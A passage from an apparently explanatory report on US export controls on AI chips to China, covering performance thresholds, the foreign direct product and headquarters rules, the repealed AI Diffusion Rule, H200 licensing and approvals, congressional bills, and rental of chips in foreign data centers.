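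In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and the new chip could still do AI work, she would restrict it the next day. But the H20 did not require a license until April 2025, after she had left office.

Fixed limits also become outdated, a problem regulators have dealt with before. Until 2006, BIS rated computers with a formula that counted short operations, which are operations on numbers with few bits. By then cheap processors performed them routinely, and *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule in the Federal Register, found that counting them could double a computer's apparent scientific computing power, so BIS replaced the formula. AI now relies on short operations, and TPP counts them again.

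BIS has also raised its limit for whole computers as ordinary machines got faster. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule noted that this limit was about to rise from 29 trillion to 70 trillion weighted operations per second. For chips, by contrast, BIS has tightened the limit. In 2023 it kept the 4,800 TPP figure and added density tests for chips below it. Meanwhile, Nvidia's leading chips went from about 5,000 TPP with the A100 to more than 35,000 with the B200, announced in 2024. The best chip a Chinese company can buy without a license therefore falls further behind the leading chips each year, even if BIS doesn't change its rules.

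This is an advantage of a fixed threshold for a government that wants to hold China back, but it also means that a growing number of ordinary products cross the threshold over time, as the RTX 4090 did. BIS exempted consumer chips below 4,800 TPP partly to keep the density tests from catching more and more of them. It told commenters that it would review the limits regularly and might need to change some.

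The limits in entry 3A090 also apply to each chip separately, although developers train models on thousands of chips. The density test stops companies from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones, but a chip below both limits remains outside the entry no matter how many a customer orders.

One part of BIS's rules now sets a threshold on total computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a license to supply restricted chips to a data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to remote use and does not limit how many uncontrolled chips a company can buy.

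Companies have objected to changes in the line as well as to where it is drawn. Several asked BIS to consult them before publishing rules and to allow more time before the rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But a sudden change can leave a company holding products it designed to comply with the old rule. The 2023 chip rule included a 30-day delay for most of its changes.

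Other commenters warned that Chinese suppliers would fill any gap American companies left. BIS acknowledged the risk and said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself. By that reasoning, BIS would have to reconsider the line once Chinese companies could make large numbers of chips just above it, because American companies would then lose sales without the restriction keeping such chips out of China.

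## How do the rules reach companies and factories outside the listed countries?

Nvidia can sell a chip in Asia without the chip ever entering the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, a contractor builds it into a server, and the buyer may be a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country that faces no embargo. A license requirement that covered only shipments from the United States to China would miss these sales, so BIS also requires licenses for other destinations, applies the EAR to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and extends license requirements to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate.

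### Destinations that need a license

From October 2022, exporters needed a license to send China advanced computing items (the chips and servers in entries 3A090 and 4A090). BIS worried that Chinese buyers would get the same hardware through third countries. Effective 17 November 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also introduced the TPP and density limits, extended the requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5.

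Countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, two columns of partner countries, are exempt. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but also in A:6. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says about 40 countries were covered before November 2026, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says they include most of the Middle East.

BIS reviews license applications for D:5 countries and Macau with a presumption of denial, apart from the case-by-case route it opened in January 2026 for certain chips going to China and Macau. For countries in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5, the 2023 rule set a presumption of approval, under which officials grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Buyers in those countries lose that presumption if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Even when BIS expects to approve a sale, officials learn from the application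 who is buying the chips and where they will go.

The license requirements for high-bandwidth memory and many chipmaking machines apply only to shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries. Under the June 2026 text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, Samsung could ship the memory to a packaging plant in Malaysia without a license, unless another control applied to the buyer.

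### How the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to Shenzhen may contain no American parts at all. BIS claims jurisdiction over it because of how TSMC made it, under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. BIS treats a foreign-made item as a "direct product" in either of two cases:

- A company made it directly from specified technology or software.
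- A factory made it, and either the whole factory or a major component of the factory is itself the direct product of specified technology or software.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. TSMC's factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A single essential machine of this kind brings a factory's chips within the definition.

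For an H100 leaving Taiwan, the analysis has four steps:

1. The chip must be an advanced computing item. The H100 qualifies because it is in 3A090.a.
2. It must be a direct product in one of the two ways above. TSMC's machinery satisfies this condition.
3. It must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. In 2022 that essentially meant China. In 2023 BIS added the other D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations and companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Since January 2025 the rule has covered every country.
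4. If the chip passes all three tests, it is subject to the EAR. The seller must then work out separately whether the sale needs a license.

An H100 that goes from Taiwan to a carmaker in Germany is subject to the EAR but normally needs no license. If the carmaker resells it to a company in Shenzhen, that sale needs one.

The worldwide scope in the third step came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS has since repealed most of that rule but kept this part, as Morrison Foerster points out. Under the 2023 scope, a Taiwanese-made chip going to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia would usually have been outside the EAR, so BIS could not have required a license for it. The license requirement that BIS imposed on Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026 would have far less effect without the wider scope.

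Some of BIS's other foreign direct product rules apply only to companies on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive items under the EAR. One of these rules, which BIS wrote with Huawei in mind, can cover a foreign-made wafer that will go into a part Huawei has ordered, even if Huawei never handles the wafer. The rule for advanced computing items doesn't require BIS to name anyone, so it also applies to companies BIS has never heard of.

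The rule can apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq, and advised companies to confirm with the supplier first that every required authorization was in place. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American software to design the chips, or that a factory had used American equipment to make them, without a license.

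### Foreign factories that work for Chinese designers

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce it. As of June 2026, the regulations required a license to send the production technology for a covered chip out of Macau or a D:5 country if a company headquartered there had developed the technology with software subject to the EAR. The requirement did not apply to technology going to a country in A:5 or A:6. Most of the leading foundries are in South Korea, which is in A:5, and Taiwan, which is in A:6. BIS therefore depends mainly on the foundries, which need a license to ship the finished chips to the Chinese customer.

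Foundries often can't tell from a design whether the finished chip belongs in 3A090.a. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain chips made with advanced processes belong there unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is based in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or has an ultimate parent there. According to Legal 500, manufacturers now also need a license, whatever the destination, for 3A090.a chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized.

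The rules affect more than Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers headquartered outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5 and Taiwan cannot become authorized. This includes Israeli companies, and the law firm expects immediate disruption for those that BIS had not already approved.

An allied government can restrict its own companies' sales to China or leave the United States to do it. In June 2026, a BIS license requirement for certain foreign-made chipmaking machines going to China exempted sellers in named countries and in any country whose government applied equivalent controls. The exemption did not cover sellers with a Chinese parent company. Japan put advanced chipmaking equipment on its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

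### The headquarters rule

If license requirements depended only on destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where chips can be sent without a license. BIS addressed this in the same 2023 rule. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a license for advanced computing items meant for any company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there, wherever the items are going. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so the requirement still applies when a Cayman Islands holding company sits between the buyer and its Chinese owner.

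Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen owns a subsidiary in Singapore. In the spring of 2026 the subsidiary orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s, from a manufacturer in Taiwan for a data center in Malaysia. The manufacturer should reason as follows:

1. The H100 is in 3A090.a and the servers containing it are in 4A090.a.
2. The servers are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, although no American company has to take part in the sale.
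3. Malaysia is not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so in the spring of 2026 the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement that BIS enforces.
4. The buyer's ultimate parent is in China, so the sale needs a license anyway.
5. Because of the Chinese parent, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial and will almost certainly refuse it.

Before 19 November 2026, the manufacturer could have shipped the servers without a license if a Malaysian company had placed the same order. That sale now needs a license too, because of the new requirement for Malaysia. An American company's subsidiary can still receive the servers without a license if the seller files certain reports.

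The Singapore subsidiary could also pay for the servers while a Malaysian firm takes delivery and runs them. BIS maintains that this arrangement has always needed a license too. The regulation covers items "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight, when BIS explained the November rule, it interpreted those words to include sales in which such a company is the direct or indirect purchaser, as well as data centers that mainly serve such a company remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned renting, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past remote access "contestable".

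The rule has weaknesses that rewording can't fully fix. A seller has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, and a buyer that wants to hide a Chinese parent has good reason to lie. A company can also separate itself legally from its Chinese parent and keep serving the same people. Under its separate November 2026 rule on data centers, BIS expects sellers to check for direct or indirect control as well as ownership, to stop companies from avoiding that rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

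### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips from a list of destinations to the whole world, then used exceptions and quotas to give countries different levels of access.

| Countries | Access to 3A090.a chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Largely unrestricted for companies based there |
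| Most other countries | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, plus separate allowances |
| D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Buyers had substantial allowances separate from the country caps. A customer in the middle group could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS could also approve data center operators in advance. An approved operator from the middle group would have had its own limit in each country. One from the United States or a close partner could build in many countries but place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country in the middle group.

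BIS also created a control on model weights, to keep D:5 countries from copying models they could not train. Companies would have needed a license to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 1e26 operations, a fifth of the number estimated for Grok 4. BIS added another foreign direct product rule so that the control could apply to weights a company produced in a foreign data center equipped with American-designed chips.

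BIS treated the whole world as one system because a Chinese company that cannot buy chips at home can look for them or rent them in any country with a large supply. Caps would have limited that supply without requiring officials to catch each diversion, but they would also have restricted many buyers with no connection to China.

Those buyers and their suppliers objected. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD expected the caps to push some countries toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American companies for AI. The European Commission objected to second-tier status for friendly countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so companies in Poland and Portugal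 would have faced limits that companies in Germany and Spain would not have.

The chipmakers' warning that countries might switch to Chinese chips depended on Chinese suppliers having enough to export. The diplomatic complaint did not depend on Chinese supply, because it concerned the United States asking governments to accept limits on their AI industries and also help keep chips from China. Countries that resented the limits might have been less willing to help.

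BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It cited the burden on companies, tension with second-tier partners and harm to American innovation (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*).

### The gap that BIS closed in May 2026

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. News reports described the rule as already rescinded, but in June 2026 the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still contained both the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights.

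This created an unexpected problem for the headquarters rule. Until January 2025, that rule was a separate requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, into section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. The part covering 3A090.b chips stayed in section 744.23.

Exporters then had to guess what BIS's announcement meant. The headquarters rule for the top chips now existed only as part of the worldwide requirement. If BIS was not enforcing that requirement, a seller could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a license to buy H100s. But the same subsidiary would still have needed a license for weaker 3A090.b chips.

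BIS probably did not intend such an odd result. Its May 2025 promise also covered only the Diffusion Rule's *new* requirements, and the headquarters rule was older. Mondaq's summary of the announcement listed the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies worldwide among the controls that remained. Still, the regulation's text did not separate old requirements from new ones, and BIS took more than a year to publish a clear answer.

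In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS stated that exporters still needed a license to send 3A090.a chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's decision not to enforce the worldwide license requirement applied only to other buyers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to industry confusion.

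BIS presented this as an explanation of existing law rather than a new restriction, which implies that sellers who had relied on the other reading might have broken the rules. It referred them to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. It was more lenient with data centers already running such chips, telling legitimate operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing the hardware.

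### The law since November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. According to a BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the country tiers and caps, the control on model weights and the system for approving data centers in advance. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule and one license exception, for companies that need to ship chips abroad for manufacturing. A company can now export a frontier model's weights without the license that the Diffusion Rule would have required, although other EAR controls on end users and end uses may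 still apply.

The headquarters rule no longer depends on how BIS interprets a regulation that BIS has chosen not to enforce. Holland & Knight quotes the requirement from section 744.23, where it was originally located, and BIS describes it in the preamble as a current restriction.

### How the United Arab Emirates changed groups

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has never been subject to the D:5 chip restrictions as a country, but exporters had needed a license to send it advanced chips since 2023 because it was in D:4, for missile technology. It was also in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons. BIS controls both columns itself, so it could change them without waiting for the State Department to amend its arms embargo list, as it did in Cambodia's case.

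On 10 July 2026 BIS removed both marks and added the UAE to A:5, a column that otherwise consists mostly of close allies. The preamble to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register cites military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States, a 2025 agreement on AI, and the UAE's own export controls. Some of the effects were unrelated to AI. For example, exporters could now use a license exception to send certain drones to the UAE for display at a trade show.

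For an ordinary country, leaving D:4 and joining A:5 would have ended the license requirement for chips. BIS kept it for the UAE by naming the country separately and then exempting selected recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.
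- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by the April 2027 date or reapply for approval. Approval does not override the controls in part 744 of the EAR, which include the headquarters rule, so G42 cannot use its exemption to buy servers for a Chinese company.

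In July, 3A090.a chips still needed a license for the UAE under the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which BIS went on enforcing there. When BIS repealed that requirement in November, it had to write a new one for the UAE. Holland & Knight therefore lists the UAE's license requirement as new, although Emirati buyers had needed licenses for three years. Legal 500 reports that under the new rule, most shipments of these chips to the UAE need a license, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and the recipients approved in July remain exempt.

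Countries can also lose access. In the November rule, BIS warned that it might downgrade the export-control status of a government that tolerates evasion. It also let the commerce secretary add countries to the five that now need licenses because of diversion. Neither step requires a country to be under an arms embargo or listed in D:5.

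## What has the United States allowed to be sold to China?

Since 2025 the United States has licensed two of Nvidia's data-center chips for sale in China, the H20 and the much faster H200, along with comparable chips from AMD. By May 2026 BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. Far fewer arrived, mainly because the Chinese government limited imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China.

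### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring one. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308.

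The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

Chinese officials then discouraged the purchases Washington had just allowed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s.

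### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25%. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had also asked to sell chips from its newer Blackwell generation, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

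BIS wrote the new policy into the EAR with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have both:

- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, counting all of the chip's memory, inside or outside its package

AMD's MI325X is the best chip that fits under these limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 is well under both limits.

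The exporter must ship the chips from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. It must also give BIS evidence or assurances on several points:

- **US supply:** The exports will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips.
- **Foundry capacity:** Making the chips will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
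- **Volume:** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be at most 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use at home.
- **End users:** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no prohibited party will get remote access.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and physical security for the chips. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other destinations.
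- **Testing:** An independent laboratory based in the United States will confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment. It may test a sample from each batch.

An exporter that does not commit to providing the certification faces a presumption of denial.

The volume cap counts American sales since a product's launch, so every H200 that Nvidia has sold in the United States raises the number it may send to China. The cap also makes it hard for Nvidia to sell a chip only in China, as it did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. In the preamble, BIS limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, although the regulatory text contains no such date.

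A Chinese buyer that rents out chips sold under the January rule also needs BIS's permission to transfer model weights trained on them to any user not listed on the license. This condition is narrower than the worldwide control on weights that BIS repealed in November.

Reexports to China and sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. A company in Shenzhen can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s at home but not for its data center in Malaysia. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from the German news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips destined for Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS did not explain in the rule why it treats a Chinese company more strictly abroad than at home.

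### The 25% tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule gives Nvidia a reason to send chips bound for China through the United States. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. The US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips arrive. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026, under a law that allows import duties on national security grounds. Chips for American data centers are exempt.

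Some reports describe the tariff as a 25% share of revenue. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, attribute it to BIS's January rule, but the rule contains no such charge. The difference between a tariff and a revenue share matters legally because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, while Congress can authorize taxes on imports. An opponent could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in practice, since Nvidia imports these chips only to re-export them.

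### How the H200 compares with other chips

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same computing power as the H100, and its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | TPP compared with the H200 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Can a company in China buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 | With a US license |
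| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 0.8 | 3,200 | Yes, made for the Chinese market |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 4,800 | With a US license |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 1.3 | 6,000 | With a US license |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 8.8 | 22,000 | No |

Nvidia's H200 has about a quarter more computing power than the Ascend 910C, one of the fastest Chinese chips by that measure, and 50% more memory bandwidth. The H200 is also especially useful for training because it works with Nvidia's software, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

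Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, is two generations ahead of the H200. It reaches its highest speeds in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so its lead is smaller in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even so, the January rule left American companies with much better chips than Chinese companies could legally import.

The change meant that a Chinese developer would need about 160,000 H200s for the training run in the earlier example, instead of more than a million H20s. The H200 also has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers cannot legally import as a separate part.

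### What BIS approved

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential BIS licensing tables. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, according to HeadTopics. Almost 580,000 were Nvidia's, as Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) relays from the Washington Post. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists several of the buyers:

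| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| Others (by subtraction) | about 308,000 | none |

The licenses were for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. If all the Nvidia chips were H200s and all the AMD chips were MI325Xs, the approved chips would have the combined computing power of about 975,000 H100s. That is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and well above its estimate for xAI.

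Companies asked for far more chips than BIS approved. BIS approved 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips Alibaba requested, but it approved the full requests of Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to Eastland and Ford.

The tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". BIS later approved more buyers. Forkast reports that the buyers approved by mid-July included a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, the server maker Maginfra and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft.

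### What reached China

No H200s had reached Chinese buyers by May 2026. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

China's own restrictions were the main obstacle to sales. Beijing wants China to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to turn first to Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

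In August, China approved its first imports case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. That left few places to put the chips, because the January rule does not allow case-by-case review for Chinese-owned data centers in other countries. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions, since it is outside the mainland but counts as China under the EAR.

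Reuters reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, citing two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small quantities had also come through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-center revenue. China accounted for less than 1% in the previous quarter, so sales for the two quarters totaled less than $3.5 billion. At that total, 600,000 chips would have cost under $6,000 each. Servers with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier, or more than $37,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

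On 17 November, a week after Huang resigned, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had included no sales of them in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Exports can still be licensed, because the November 2026 rule on data centers kept case-by-case review for these chips.

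Chinese companies are also buying weaker Nvidia products that comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in its latest quarter. However, the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing might restrict these cards too.

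### The case for selling

Supporters argue that the sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" when announcing the January rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

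The argument about dependence is that developers write and tune their software for particular chips, so switching is expensive. If Chinese companies keep using Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, revenue and the feedback they need to improve, and the United States would keep the option of cutting off supply later.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports support part of this argument, since Chinese officials would have less reason to impose them if they thought dependence on Nvidia was harmless. But the limits also prevent the sales from having the intended effect. If companies use H200s only for training and Chinese chips for inference, Chinese chipmakers keep a large part of their home market.

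The government's direct revenue has been small so far. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in about $600 million a quarter, if customs valued the chips at Nvidia's selling price.

### The case against selling

Critics argue that the chips add to China's training capacity and so weaken the main advantage the United States has in AI. China already has excellent engineers, plenty of data, subsidized electricity and popular AI apps, so privileged access to the best chips is America's "ace card", according to testimony that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published for a January House hearing (FDD, 2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing did not expect China to overtake the United States soon, but all warned that more American chips could greatly help Beijing's AI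 and military ambitions.

The two sides disagree largely about whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's total computing power. Prices suggest a chip shortage in China, in which case most H200s would add to the total. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. If Huawei could supply every customer, blocking the H200 would mostly move sales to Huawei.

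The small number of chips delivered so far limits the harm. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s running for 90 days could do about 3.1e25 operations, close to the estimated size of the GLM-4-Plus training run. The chips let several companies train models with roughly as much compute as a leading Chinese model from 2024, far less than the 5e26 operations estimated for Grok 4. If Beijing let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, the critics' case would be much stronger.

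Critics also object to the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for such companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department responded that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

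Part of this criticism depends on timing. Tencent has been on the Pentagon list since January 2025, but the Pentagon formally added the other three in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licenses. It had named them in a February version of the list that it then withdrew. Being listed does not by itself block exports, which depend on BIS's own rules and Entity List. The overlap shows that the two departments judge Chinese companies by different standards, but it is not evidence that any of the chips went to military use.

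Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, alleges that two intended buyers, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, are front companies for chip smuggling. HeadTopics reports that the New York Times found largely empty offices at their business addresses. If Mast is right, a front company received BIS approval and passed the screening that the January rule relies on.

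### Bills in Congress

Mast also sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, the main bill on chip sales. It would give Congress 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a particular export license. The bill would also require the administration to write a national security strategy before allowing exports to countries of concern, and speed up exports to allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) states that the bill would write some of the January rule's security requirements into law.

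Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. The approved version included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Trump's supporters attacked the bill as a challenge to his authority.

A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, so the bill might stop few sales that a president strongly wanted. But it would require the administration to tell Congress about licenses before issuing them, so lawmakers would not have to wait months to learn who the buyers were.

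Other proposals would restrict sales more directly or put American customers first:

- The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced in December 2025, would make BIS refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy, for 30 months.
- A provision in an early version of the 2026 defense bill would have given American buyers priority for scarce AI chips. Congress dropped it, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. BIS's certification on US supply covers some of the same ground.
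- The Chip Security Act, which Mast's committee approved in March 2026, would require ways to check where exported chips are.

In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a version of the annual defense bill that included the AI Overwatch Act, according to Forkast. Congress often passes contested measures this way because it enacts a defense bill every year. The act had not become law by 20 November. Mast's committee has since asked Kessler to testify about the licenses in early December.

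## Can Chinese companies rent the chips they cannot buy?

A Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip can still rent one over a network from a data center in another country. On the usual reading of the rules, nobody needed a license for this until November 2026. Estimates from that year put rented chips at between a fifth and a little over a third of China's AI computing power. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a license to supply restricted chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have until February 2027 to get a license.

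### How renting worked

In the spring of 2026, a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owner could legally serve a developer in Beijing as follows:

1. The cloud company buys servers containing H100s, which at that time needs no license that BIS enforces.
2. The cloud company rents the servers to the developer. The chips stay in Malaysia, and BIS does not regard the sale of computing capacity as an export.
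3. The developer sends its code and data over the network and runs the training itself.
4. The developer downloads the finished weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 13 minutes.

The developer ends up with the same model it would have trained on chips in Beijing.

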